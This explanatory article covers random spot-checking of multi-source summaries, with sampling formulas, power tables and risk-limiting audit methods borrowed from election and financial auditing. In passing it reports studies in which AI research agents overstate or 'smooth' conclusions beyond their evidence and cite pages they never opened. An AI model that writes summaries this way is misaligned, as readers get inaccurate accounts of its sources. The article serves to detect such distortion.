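# Random spot-checking of multi-source summaries and its power to detect distortion

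## What a multi-source summary claims and what a spot check tests

A multi-source summary, such as a literature review, a policy brief, or a cited report that an AI research tool writes on request, condenses many documents into a few sentences. Suppose a summary contains the sentence "most studies find that the treatment works", which cites 40 studies. The summarizer (the person or AI system that wrote the summary) counted 32 that support the treatment and 8 that do not. The sentence is an aggregate claim, a statement about a body of sources as a whole, and none of the 40 papers contains it. A reader can test it by reading all 40. A spot check takes less work because the checker (a person or an AI system) draws only a few of the sources at random and compares each with the summary.

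Financial auditors also check samples of invoices and bank entries. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), issued by Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, defines audit sampling as testing part of a population to draw conclusions about all of it.

### What the sentence leaves open

A claim about what "most studies find" is based on a count. McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call this method vote counting in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviews of health treatments. A reviewer sorts the results into those that show benefit and those that show harm, then compares the number in each group. McKenzie and Brennan observe that authors often do this without noticing, when they use phrases such as "most studies found", and that they then rarely report how they sorted the results.

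The rule for sorting papers can change how many count as support. Two trials might estimate the same benefit while only the larger one reaches statistical significance. Sorting by the direction of the effect counts both trials for the treatment, while sorting by significance counts only the larger one. So two summarizers using different rules could read the same 40 papers without error, and one could report 32 in support while the other reported far fewer. McKenzie and Brennan accept sorting by direction and call sorting by significance unacceptable.

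A plain count also gives every study the same weight, whatever its size, so 32 small trials that found slight benefits count for more than eight large trials that found harm. The word "most" is loose too, because it literally means more than half, but many people take it to mean well above half. The difference hardly matters at 32 of 40, or 80%, but it would at 21 of 40. A checker has to settle these points before opening any of the studies. Otherwise, a disagreement with the summarizer may only reflect different sorting rules.

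### Why readers sample, and why quotations are not enough

Readers spot-check a summary mainly because checking all of it against its sources takes so much reading. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) measured reports that AI systems wrote in answer to 65 open-ended research questions. The typical report from Claude Opus 5.5 was about 1,300 words long and drew on about 19 documents totaling about 138,000 words. The typical Gemini Deep Research report was about 4,900 words long and drew on an average of 39 documents totaling about 255,000 words. At 250 words a minute, the Gemini report takes about 20 minutes to read and its sources take about 17 hours.

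The summarizer may not have done that reading either. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and worked mostly from search snippets, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI tools across the research process, finds more generally that these tools can often produce plausible research text faster than they can establish that it is correct.

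An AI checker could open all 40 papers, and for some purposes that is enough, but there is no settled standard for what counts as a failure. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that automated verifiers agree on which citations have support but disagree on which ones to flag, so the measured rate of bad citations depends on the verifier. The paper's remedy is to anchor evaluation on human judgments. Human reading time is limited, so someone still has to choose which papers a person will read. IAASA notes that for small populations, sampling may be less efficient than other ways of getting the evidence. If a high-stakes decision depends on 40 papers, it may be sensible to read them all.

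Backing claims with quotations works fairly well when one source can settle the claim. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a model trained to back each answer with a passage from a web page. Software confirms that the passage is word for word, and human raters judge whether it supports the answer. On a set of short factual questions, raters found 80% of the best version's answers both plausible and supported.

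A quotation from one source cannot verify a claim about most sources. Menick and colleagues give the example "less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word 'foam'". No article contains this figure, and a quotation from any one plant article cannot establish it. They write that such statistical claims "require stronger protocols". They also warn that a cited study can look convincing to a reader who does not know that several others failed to replicate it.

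An opponent also can't refute a majority claim with a quotation. For a claim like "No US President was ever an AI researcher", Menick and colleagues suggest letting an adversary search for a counterexample, since a single one would be enough. But a trial with no benefit doesn't refute a claim about "most studies", because the summarizer already concedes eight such trials. The relevant evidence is the share of papers that match the summarizer's description, among papers that nobody picked for their content.

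### The pool, the cited list and the source table

The denominator of a share can be either the pool or the cited list. The pool is every source that is relevant to the question under a rule fixed in advance, such as "all randomized trials of this treatment in adults", whether or not the summarizer cites it. The cited list is the set of sources that the summarizer names, here 40.

In auditing, "population" means both the set the auditor samples from and the set the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about. With a summary, these two sets can easily differ. The checker samples from the cited list, because it is printed at the end, while the phrase "most studies" suggests a conclusion about the pool. IAASA requires auditors to obtain evidence that the population they sample from is complete, but readers of summaries rarely have such evidence.

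The third document a checker wants is a source table, in which the summarizer states what each source found, one row per source. Suppose a checker opens one of the 40 papers and finds no benefit. If the summarizer gave only the total, the checker cannot tell whether this is a mistake or one of the 8 contrary studies. But if row 17 in the table reads "supports the treatment" and paper 17 reports no effect, the row is clearly wrong.

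McKenzie and Brennan recommend tables of this sort partly so that readers can verify the reviewers' interpretation. Fu and Schneider (2025), in *Engineering the Reproducible Literature Review Section for Scholarly Publications and Grant Applications*, propose that authors submit a machine-readable bibliography and a graph linking each assertion to the passages that support it, for a reviewer or editor to inspect. Most AI tools fall short of this. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a critique of AI research agents, points out that their final reports do not record how the agent weighed conflicting evidence. A checker who wants a source table will often have to ask for one.

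### Four ways the claim can fail

**Misreporting** occurs when a cited source does not say what the summarizer attributes to it. For example, a row may read "supports" when the paper found nothing. *From Fluent to Verifiable* cites an audit of AI research systems in which citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%, depending on the system. Human authors also misreport sources. Fu and Schneider cite a 2015 meta-analysis that found such errors in about a quarter of medical citations. Opening cited sources can detect this problem if the sample includes a misreported one. A single error would not overturn the aggregate claim, since 12 of the 32 supporting rows would have to be wrong before support fell to 20 of 40 and "most" stopped being true.

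**Wrong addition** occurs when every row of the source table is correct but the total is wrong. For example, the summary might give the total as 32 supporting studies when the table lists 27. Opening the papers would not reveal the error, because each one is described faithfully. A checker can find it by recounting the table, which takes a minute and involves no sampling. A subtler error is to count the wrong thing. McKenzie and Brennan work through an invented review of 15 trials that reported 32 measures of patient satisfaction between them, from one to eleven per trial. Counting measures instead of trials would give one trial up to eleven votes, so they insist that each study contribute one outcome. Opening a few papers might expose this error if two of them described the same trial, but a checker should not rely on that.

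**Omission** occurs when contrary sources in the pool are left out of the cited list. Suppose 30 further trials exist and none found a benefit. Then only 32 of 70 trials support the treatment, about 46%, and the aggregate claim is false as a statement about the pool. Checking all 40 cited papers cannot reveal this, because each is described accurately and the total is right. Detecting the omission requires a separate search of the pool. Omission that favours one conclusion is cherry-picking, whether or not anyone intended it.

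In another kind of distortion, all 32 studies support a narrower claim than the one in the summary. Perhaps they found a modest improvement over eight weeks in adults with mild symptoms, but the sentence reads "the treatment works". Singha Roy and colleagues use the term "smoothing" for a conclusion drawn from many documents that has some real support among them but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. They point out that each cited document can individually "support" a claim that omits necessary qualifications.

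The study's software reads the cited documents twice for each main conclusion, once for supporting passages and once for anything a sceptic would raise. A language model then scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. Across seven systems and four sets of questions, at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or worse in every case, and for Gemini Deep Research the share was 85 to 93%. The problem looks widespread, though these rates are probably too high. When two people scored 73 of the conclusions by hand, one of them agreed with only 62% of the model's scores of 3 or worse.

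Whether a spot check catches an omitted limitation depends on what the checker asks. A checker who asks only "does this paper support the treatment?" will answer yes for every paper checked. One who also records whom the treatment helped, for how long and by how much may see the problem in the first paper, since a limitation that runs through the whole literature will appear in any paper drawn.

### Power and false alarms

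A spot check can pass a distorted summary because the sample happened to look fine, or it can raise an alarm over a sound one. IAASA distinguishes the same two errors in auditing and treats missing a misstatement as more serious, since it can lead to a wrong opinion on the accounts, while a false alarm usually leads to extra work. The power of a check is the probability that it raises an alarm when the summary is distorted by a stated amount, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that it does so when the summary is not distorted.

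An urn of ten balls can illustrate a summary's claim and a spot check. According to the label, nine balls are white and one is black. The checker draws two without looking and raises an alarm if either is black.

If the label is right, the two drawn balls include the single black one with probability 2/10, so the false-alarm rate is 20%. If the urn instead holds five black balls, both drawn balls are white with probability 5/10 × 4/9 = 2/9, so the check raises an alarm with probability 7/9, or about 78%. This probability is the check's power against that much distortion. With only two black balls, the same check has a power of about 38%, so a power figure means little unless the amount of distortion is stated with it.

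The checker could use a stricter rule and raise an alarm only when both balls are black. This eliminates false alarms, because a correctly labelled urn has only one black ball. But power against an urn with five black balls drops to 5/10 × 4/9, about 22%. For a fixed number of draws, reducing false alarms usually reduces power too.

The black balls on the label stand for the 8 contrary studies that the summarizer concedes, so finding one of them does not show that the summary is wrong. With a source table, a black ball is a row that disagrees with its paper. An accurate table has no such rows, so a single real mismatch proves an error. All of this assumes that the checker reads the papers correctly. A checker who misreads a paper may flag a correct row or pass a wrong one, and the disagreement among automated verifiers suggests that software makes these mistakes too. IAASA calls this non-sampling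 risk, and checking more sources does not remove it.

### Random draws and convenient ones

The urn calculation depended on every ball having the same chance of being drawn. If the checker instead takes the two balls on top, the fraction 5/10 no longer applies, and the chance of an alarm depends on how someone filled the urn.

Readers who check a summary informally tend to open the first reference, a paper they already know, or one that is free to download. Suppose 12 of the 40 rows are wrong and all 12 concern papers behind a paywall. A reader who opens only free papers will never find an error, however many they open. If the 12 errors were instead in the first 12 rows, a reader who started at the top would find one immediately. The amount of distortion is the same, but the chance of detecting it goes from zero to 100%. The reader can't tell which case applies without already knowing where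 the errors are. With a random sample, the chance of finding an error depends only on the number of errors, the size of the list and the size of the sample, not on where the errors are. A convenient selection can still turn up a real error, but a clean result from one has no known meaning.

IAASA likewise defines statistical sampling as requiring random selection, a known probability of selection for each item, and the use of probability theory to evaluate the result. "Haphazard" selection, where the auditor tries to be fair but follows no structured technique, does not qualify. The standard advises against skipping items that are difficult to locate and favouring the first or last entries on a page. It also advises against taking a block of neighbouring items, which tend to resemble each other, and against using fixed intervals that match a pattern in the list. If every fifth row of the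 source table is a contrary study, a checker who opens every fifth paper will see either all eight contrary studies or none.

A checker can draw papers at random by numbering the cited list from 1 to 40 and using a random number generator. If number 23 is behind a paywall, the checker may be tempted to use number 24 because it is easier to open, but the selection then depends partly on convenience. IAASA allows a replacement only when the test does not apply to the selected item, as with a properly voided cheque. If the document is missing and no other suitable test is possible, the auditor must count the item as an error. This rule is harsh when applied to summaries, and it will produce some false alarms against honest summarizers who cite hard-to-find papers. But without it, a wrong row would most easily go undetected if it concerned a paper that nobody can open.

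## How many sources to check to catch a misreported one

Suppose the summarizer supplies a source table for the 40 studies, and the checker compares randomly chosen rows with the original papers. Since a single misreported row proves the table wrong, the checker needs to know how likely a sample is to include one.

### The chance of meeting at least one

The arithmetic is simplest for a checker who puts each paper back before drawing the next, so that the same paper can come up twice. If a share p of the rows is misreported, each draw lands on a correct row with probability 1 − p. The draws don't affect one another, so all n of them land on correct rows with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting at least one misreported row is therefore

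1 − (1 − p)^n

If 8 of the 40 rows are wrong, p is 0.2, and the probability of finding at least one error in five draws is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

In practice nobody wants to read the same paper twice. A checker who sets each paper aside does slightly better, because every correct row that turns up leaves the wrong ones as a larger share of the remainder. The first paper is correct with probability 32/40, the second with probability 31/39, and so on. Five papers in a row are correct with probability 32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38 × 29/37 × 28/36, about 31%, so the check finds an error 69% of the time. For a list of N rows with b of them wrong, the general formula is

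1 − C(N − b, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of different ways to choose n papers from N. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no misreported row. For the 40 studies, it gives these results:

| Misreported rows out of 40 | Power with 5 checks | Power with 10 checks | Power with 20 checks | Checks for 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 38 |
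| 2 | 23.7% | 44.2% | 75.6% | 31 |
| 4 | 42.7% | 70.0% | 94.7% | 21 |
| 8 | 69.4% | 92.4% | 99.8% | 12 |
| 12 | 85.1% | 98.5% | over 99.9% | 8 |

If one row is wrong, the chance of finding it equals the share of the list that the checker reads. A 95% chance requires reading 38 of the 40 papers, so reading them all takes little more work. If twelve rows were wrong, enough to overturn "most" if they all favoured the treatment, eight checks would find at least one of them 96% of the time. A fairly small check will therefore probably catch misreporting on a scale that would overturn the claim, but it will usually miss an isolated error.

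A checker without software can approximate the sample size for 95% confidence as N(1 − e^(−3/b)), a formula from Rivest's *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (2006). Sampling with replacement would take about 3N/b draws. Some of those would be repeats, so Rivest estimates how many different items they would cover and draws that many without replacement. With 8 wrong rows in 40, 15 draws with replacement would cover about 12.5 different rows, and the exact answer is 12. *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, gives a tighter approximation for election audits, (N − (b − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/b)). Rounded up, it matches every entry in the last column of the table.

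None of this supports a flat rule such as "check 10% of the references". If a fifth of the rows in a 40-row table are wrong, checking 10% means reading four papers, which catches an error only 61% of the time. In a 400-row table with the same share of errors, it means reading 40 papers, which is almost certain to catch one. For a given share of wrong rows, the number of papers needed hardly depends on the length of the list. When 20% are wrong, a 95% chance of catching an error takes 12 papers from a list of 40 and 14 from a list of several thousand. But to have the same chance of catching a single wrong row, the checker has to read 95% of the list, however long it is.

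### What a clean sample shows

Even if a checker opens ten papers and all ten match their rows, the table could still contain errors. If 8 rows were wrong, ten checks would find no errors about 8% of the time. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the 95% upper bound, which is the highest error rate that would still produce an error-free sample at least 5% of the time.

If ten draws with replacement turn up no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate p is the solution to (1 − p)^10 = 0.05, which is 26%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n after n draws without an error. Taking logarithms of the general equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right side is very close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p is about 3/n. For ten draws the rule gives 30%, slightly above the exact 26%. By 30 draws the two nearly agree, at 10% and 9.5%.

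A short list allows a slightly tighter bound because the checker has read a good part of it. After ten clean papers out of 40, up to 9 of the 40 rows could still be wrong. (Nine wrong rows would give a clean sample 5.2% of the time, and ten would give one 3.5% of the time.) After five clean papers, up to 17 rows could be wrong. It would take 12 wrong rows to overturn "most", so ten clean papers rule out misreporting that severe at the 95% level, but five do not.

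The probability that a table is fine after a clean check depends partly on how good the summarizer's tables usually are, so a 95% bound doesn't mean a 95% probability that the table is fine. If half of a summarizer's tables are perfect and the other half have eight wrong rows each, a table that passes ten checks has about a 7% chance of being a bad one. If nine in ten of the tables were bad, that chance would be about 41%. A reader with good reason to distrust a summarizer should therefore want a larger sample before relying on a clean result.

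### Finding an error and measuring the error rate

If a checker samples 10 of 40 rows and finds one misreported, the total number of misreported rows is still uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 16.

Measuring the rate usually takes far more reading. Matalonga, Amalfitano and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Discovery*, built an AI tool to screen 8,482 documents for a literature review on testing aircraft software. To measure how well the tool agreed with human researchers, they drew a random sample of 368, the number required for a 5-point margin of error at 95% confidence. The standard formula for a very long list is

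1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05²

where 1.96 is the number of standard deviations either side of the average that takes in 95% of a normal distribution. The team did not know p in advance, so they assumed 50%, the value that demands the largest sample. This gives 384, and a correction for the finite list brings it down to 368. If the aim had only been a 95% chance of meeting an error when a fifth of the decisions were wrong, 14 documents would have been enough.

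For the 40 studies, the same formula gives a sample of 37. Estimating the error rate of a short source table to within 5 points therefore means reading nearly all of it. Most spot checks of summaries are too small to estimate that rate and can at best detect errors.

The planned margin also assumes that the checkers reach a verdict on every document they draw, but the tool returned no verdict on 95 of the 368. According to the paper, three researchers took 73 or 74 documents each, for a total of at most 222. A sample of 222 would have a margin of about 6.5 points.

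*An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)*, a review of existing reviews, illustrates another problem with precision. Two people checked 1,075 extracted data fields and found 998 (92.8%) correct, with a 95% confidence interval of 91.1% to 94.2%. That is about the interval one gets by treating the fields as 1,075 separate random draws, but they came from only 25 of the 220 reviews. Errors could easily bunch in the reviews that are hardest to read, and all 77 wrong fields would fit into two of the 25. If they did bunch like that, a correct interval for the other 195 reviews would be much wider than three points.

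Even a precise error rate can hide the errors that matter most. In an early round of screening by hand, Matalonga's team rejected 1,338 of 1,506 documents. A tool that rejected everything would have agreed with the team on 89% of the documents while finding no relevant ones. For this reason Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues (2026), in *GUEST*, a set of guidelines on using generative AI in literature reviews, advise against judging screening tools by overall accuracy. They ask for separate counts of each kind of mistake, because reviewers can remove a wrongly included study later but may never recover a missed one. Overall accuracy can mislead in the same way for a source table. If the true split were 32 to 8, a summarizer who wrote "supports" in every row would be 80% accurate, but all eight errors would favour the treatment.

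### Spot checks of published meta-analyses

Medical researchers have run spot checks of this kind on meta-analyses, which pool the numerical results of several studies into one estimate. The best-known example is probably *Data extraction errors in meta-analyses that use standardized mean differences*, which Gøtzsche and colleagues published in JAMA in 2007. They randomly selected two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses and recalculated the results from the original trial reports. A standardized mean difference is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which lets reviewers combine trials that used different rating scales.

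In 17 of the 27 meta-analyses (63%), at least one of the two trials contained an error. In 10 of the 27 (37%), the recalculated result for at least one trial differed from the published one by 0.1 or more. The team then checked the pooled estimates of those ten and found errors in seven.

Checking two trials per meta-analysis found errors in 17 of 27 meta-analyses, or 63%. Each of those 17 had one or two misreported trials in the sample, so between 17 and 34 of the 54 sampled trials were misreported, or 31% to 63%. The share of meta-analyses with an error anywhere is probably higher than 63%. If a meta-analysis covers ten trials and two are misreported, a random sample of two misses both 62% of the time.

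Later authors have misreported this study too. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) gives 63% as the share of meta-analyses with a discrepancy greater than 0.1. That share was 37%, and 63% was the share with errors of any size. A checker who confirmed that the JAMA paper exists and contains the figure 63%, but didn't read what the figure refers to, would have passed this row.

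Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, checked every trial in 829 meta-analyses of treatment side effects. They compared the data for all 10,386 trials with the original papers, the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov and drug companies' websites. They could not reproduce the data for 17.0% of the trials, and 66.8% of the meta-analyses had at least one such trial. One meta-analysis recorded 482 patients with heart failure in a trial that had reported 68, because it used the number of patients who had withdrawn from treatment due to toxicity.

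If 17% of the trials in a meta-analysis are misreported, checking two at random will find an error only about 31% of the time. Checking two trials per meta-analysis would have missed many of the flawed ones that Xu and colleagues found by reading all the trials.

Most of these errors did not overturn a result. When Xu and colleagues corrected and reran 288 of the meta-analyses, the direction of the effect changed in 10 (3.5%) and statistical significance changed in 19 (6.6%). A row marked "supports the treatment" might well be correct even if its number of patients is wrong, so I would not use 17% in the formulas for the 40 studies.

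The checker should decide beforehand whether "misreported" means any wrong detail or only a wrong verdict, because the same sample has different power to detect each.

Checkers make mistakes too. Xu and colleagues double-checked the work of their four data extractors and found error rates between 0.5% and 5.4%. Mathes and colleagues describe an experiment in which both novices and people with years of experience made errors in about a quarter of the items when extracting trial data. The formula can account for misreported rows that a checker misses by using a lower p. If a checker notices only three in every four, the effective p falls from 0.2 to 0.15, and the power of five draws with replacement falls from 67% to 56%.

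### Errors too rare to sample

Sampling works badly when errors are very rare but even one matters, as with references to papers that do not exist. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an audit in which Columbia University researchers used AI to scan 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. Among the 97.1 million references they could verify, they found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers.

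That is about one reference in 24,000. By the rule of three, a checker would have to draw roughly 72,000 references at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. Fabricated references are becoming more common, though. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives that rate for the first seven weeks of the year, up from one paper in 2,828 in 2023.

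Fake references are spread unevenly across papers. In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of 30 references were invented, and checking three at random would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. But 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fakes. With two fakes in a list of 40, five random checks have a 24% chance of finding at least one.

Software can check whether a reference exists much faster than a person can read a paper, so there is no need to sample. The Columbia system looked up each reference's identifier in PubMed and Crossref, two large databases of publications, and compared the title and other details on record with those in the citing paper. It filtered the mismatches to remove false alarms, then searched for the remaining references in four databases, including Google Scholar. It classed a reference as an error if it turned up under a different identifier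 and as a fabrication if it turned up nowhere.

CIDRAP puts the system's precision at 91%, so about 9% of the references it flagged were not fabricated. This is a small problem for a single summary, since a person can look up the few flagged entries by hand. Missed fakes are harder to deal with. The papers contained 126 million references, and nearly 29 million of them went unverified. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article argued that the most blatant fakes are probably among these, because the audit left out references without a working identifier. This seems plausible insofar as an invented paper has no real identifier. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, the organization behind the handbook for health reviews, told Retraction Watch that the audit's letter to The Lancet gave too little detail about its methods.

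Checking that every reference exists does not detect misreporting. Retraction Watch's article on the Lancet letter gives the number of fabricated references as 4,406, apparently with two digits swapped, since CIDRAP and Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) both give 4,046. Software that only checked whether the letter exists would miss the discrepancy. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete are a "bigger and more important problem" than wholly invented ones. For a summary of 40 studies, it makes sense to have software look up all 40 references and to reserve the random spot checks for comparing papers with their rows in the summary.

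## How many sources to check to confirm "most studies find"

One misreported row does not show that the majority claim is false. *Auditing Elections*, a set of lecture notes, makes a similar point about vote counts. Researchers used to ask how many ballots officials must check to have a good chance of finding an error when the reported result is wrong. The notes call this "not the best question to ask" because a hand check of paper ballots will probably turn up a misread ballot whoever won. An audit should instead give strong evidence that the reported winner won, or lead to a full count that corrects the result.

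Election researchers call a procedure that does this a risk-limiting audit. The method also applies to summaries because "most studies support the treatment" has the same form as "most voters chose Alice".

### "Most" as an average above one half

If each supporting study scores 1 and each contrary study scores 0, the claimed 32 of 40 gives an average of 0.8. "Most" is true exactly when the average of the 40 scores is above 1/2, so the claim holds with 21 supporting studies (an average of 0.525) but fails with 20 (an average of 0.5). *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) shows that many election rules reduce to statements that the averages of lists of non-negative numbers are above 1/2. Under this framework, known as SHANGRLA, one statistical test can be used for all of those rules, and also for "most studies".

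The checker must decide how to score inconclusive studies. In SHANGRLA, a ballot that favours neither candidate scores 1/2. Suppose 18 studies find a benefit, 10 find harm and 12 are unclear. If the unclear ones score 1/2, the average is 0.6 and the claim passes, but this only means that more studies found a benefit than found harm. Only 45% of the studies found a benefit, so if "most" means more than half of all the studies, the unclear ones should score 0.

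Stark's version for elections that require a super-majority suits a stricter reading of "most". If the bar is two-thirds, each supporting study scores 0.75 and each contrary one 0, and the average exceeds 1/2 exactly when support exceeds two-thirds. The claimed 32 of 40 averages 0.6, so it passes. If six of those 32 rows were wrong, support would fall to 26 of 40, which is below two-thirds, whereas it would take 12 wrong rows to lose a simple majority.

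### What a risk limit promises

The risk limit is the largest chance, fixed in advance, of accepting a false aggregate claim. If only 20 of the 40 studies support the treatment, a risk limit of 5% means the checker has at least a 95% chance of going on to read all 40 and finding that the claim is false.

Lindeman and Stark (2012), in an introduction to these audits, warn that people sometimes mistake the risk limit for the chance that the final result is wrong. That chance also depends on how reliable the summarizer usually is, as it does with a clean sample of rows.

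A claim that hasn't passed may still be true, because the sample may have been unrepresentative by chance. According to the lecture notes, only a full count can overturn a reported result.

### Betting on the claimed majority

When the summarizer gives only a total, the checker has to run a polling check, which classifies sampled papers afresh and uses nothing from the summary except the claimed 80%. The standard method for elections comes from Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012), in *BRAVO*, and builds on a test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. For the 40 studies it works like this:

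1. Start a running total at 1.
2. Draw a paper at random and decide whether it supports the treatment.
3. If it does, multiply the total by 1.6. If it doesn't, multiply by 0.4.
4. If the total reaches 20, stop and accept that most studies support the treatment.
5. Otherwise draw again, or give up sampling and read everything.

A randomly checked paper supports the finding 80% of the time if the summarizer's claim is right and 50% of the time if the studies are evenly divided. Each supporting paper therefore multiplies the odds of the claim over an even split by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each contrary paper multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

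Six supporting papers in a row bring the total to 16.8 and a seventh brings it to 26.8, so seven are enough. A contrary paper cancels almost exactly two supporting ones, because 1.6 × 1.6 × 0.4 is 1.02. The checker therefore needs ten papers in all if one is contrary, and thirteen if two are.

The threshold of 20 comes from the 5% risk limit, since 1/0.05 = 20. Stark (2022), in *ALPHA*, explains this by treating the total as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with $1 and bets 60% of the current amount on "supports" each time. If the studies are evenly split, the two multipliers average exactly 1, so the game is fair. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, because a higher chance would make the average total more than the original $1. If fewer than half of the studies support the treatment, the gambler's odds are worse.

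This guarantee holds however many papers are checked, so the checker may look at the total after each one and stop as soon as it reaches 20. A false claim does not eventually pass just because someone keeps sampling. *Providence* (Broadrick, Vora and Zagórski, 2023) simulates an audit of the announced 2020 presidential result in Texas, using a related test and ballots that were actually tied. With a 10% risk limit, the evidence had to reach 10 to confirm that result. It was about 3.9 after 2,217 ballots, 0.24 after 5,970 and 0.0003 after 16,685.

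### How the margin sets the workload

The number of papers a polling check needs depends mostly on the margin m, the share of studies for the claim minus the share against it. For 80% against 20%, m is 0.6, and the multipliers 1.6 and 0.4 are 1 + m and 1 − m. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If the claim is exactly right, each draw adds on average

(1 + m)/2 × ln(1 + m) + (1 − m)/2 × ln(1 − m)

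to the logarithm of the total. For small m this is close to m²/2. The logarithm has to climb from 0 to ln(1/risk limit), so the expected number of draws is roughly

2 ln(1/risk limit) / m²

as *ClipAudit* (2017), which proposes an alternative to BRAVO, also gives it. At a 5% risk limit the top of the fraction is about 6. A claimed 80% then takes about 17 draws, a claimed 60% about 150, and a claimed 55% about 600. Halving the margin quadruples the work.

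As in the search for misreported rows, the length of a long list barely affects how many sources need checking. Lindeman and Stark calculate that a polling audit with a 10% risk limit could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California, where he received 61.1% of the vote, by checking roughly 97 of the 13.7 million ballots.

These are averages, and the actual number varies widely by chance. According to *rlacalc*, an online calculator for audit sample sizes, about a quarter of polling audits need no more than 41% of the average number of ballots, while one in ten needs more than twice the average.

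BRAVO also depends on the claimed share being about right. Suppose a summary of a very long list claims 80% support and the truth is 60%. Most of the papers do support the finding, but the total tends to shrink because contrary papers come up often enough to outweigh the supporting ones. With multipliers of 1.6 and 0.4, this happens whenever true support is below about 66%. *ClipAudit* gives an election example with a reported share of 70% and a true share of 60%, where BRAVO would probably end up examining all 50,000 ballots even though the reported winner did win.

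A checker who suspects exaggeration can set the test for a lower share from the start, but this means checking more sources than necessary if the majority is large. In *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020), BRAVO set for a 55% share took an average of 85 draws when true support was 70%, while ClipAudit took 45. When true support was 52%, BRAVO did slightly better, averaging 1,549 draws to ClipAudit's 1,630.

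Stark's ALPHA instead updates the bet as papers come in. The checker can treat the claimed 80% as the result of, say, ten earlier draws and combine these with the real ones. After three supporting papers in five, the estimate is (8 + 3)/15, or 73%, and the next multiplier on a long list is about 1.47 for a supporting paper and 0.53 for any other. The risk limit still holds, provided the checker sets each bet before seeing the next paper.

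### A list of only 40

The figures of 17, 150 and 600 assume that the checker puts each paper back before the next draw. *A Unified Evaluation* found that this assumption makes little difference when the sample is far smaller than the list. With 40 studies it makes a large difference, and 150 draws would make no sense when there are only 40 papers to check.

ALPHA handles this by asking, before each draw, what share of the unread papers would support the treatment if the full list were evenly split. Suppose the first five papers all support it. An even split of the 40 would leave 15 supporting papers among the 35 unread ones, while the summarizer's count would leave 27. A sixth supporting paper therefore multiplies the total by 27/15, or 1.8, instead of 1.6. In general, after S supporting and F contrary papers, the next multiplier is

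(32 − S)/(20 − S) for a supporting paper, and (8 − F)/(20 − F) for a contrary one.

Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) express their test in counts like these in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*. Six supporting papers in a row are now enough, because they bring the total to 23.4. The checker needs nine papers in all if one is contrary, and eleven if two are. If the summarizer's count is exactly right, the check takes 11.5 papers on average and never more than 27. If the studies are split 20 to 20, the claim passes about 3.5% of the time, which is within the 5% limit.

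As the majority narrows, the checker soon has to read almost every paper. If a summary correctly claims that 24 of 40 papers support a finding, confirming that most do takes 30 papers on average. If the count is 22 of 40, it takes about 37, because the checker usually has to keep reading until 21 supporting papers have turned up, which proves a majority without statistics.

### Comparing papers with their rows

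A source table allows a comparison check, in which the checker compares each sampled paper with its row. Suppose the table lists 32 studies that support the finding and 8 that don't. At least 12 rows would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, and a random sample of eight rows would then have a 96% chance of including an error. Eight clean rows therefore confirm the majority at a 5% risk limit. If the table lists only 24 of the 40 studies as supporting, four wrong rows are enough to eliminate the majority, and the checker needs 21 clean rows.

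Comparison's advantage over polling grows as the margin m narrows. In a long table, the majority fails only if at least m/2 of the rows are wrong, so the rule of three gives a sample of about 3 ÷ (m/2), or 6/m, rows. Polling needs about 6/m² rows. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) gives the same scaling for elections. The polling figures below are averages for an accurate claim, and the comparison figures assume that every sampled row is right.

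| Claimed support | Polling, very long list | Comparison, very long list | Polling, 40 studies | Comparison, 40 studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17 | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| 60% | 150 | 29 | 30 | 21 |
| 55% | 600 | 59 | 37 | 31 |

The table helps because it lists in advance which studies are contrary. Suppose a checker without a table draws eight papers and finds that six support the treatment and two do not. This result has a 33% chance if 32 of the 40 papers support it, and a 10% chance if only 20 do. That is fairly weak evidence, since a sample can be mixed whether or not most studies support the treatment. Now suppose a source table had marked those same two papers as contrary. All eight rows match, which is certain if the table is accurate but has only a 4% chance if 12 of its 40 rows are wrong.

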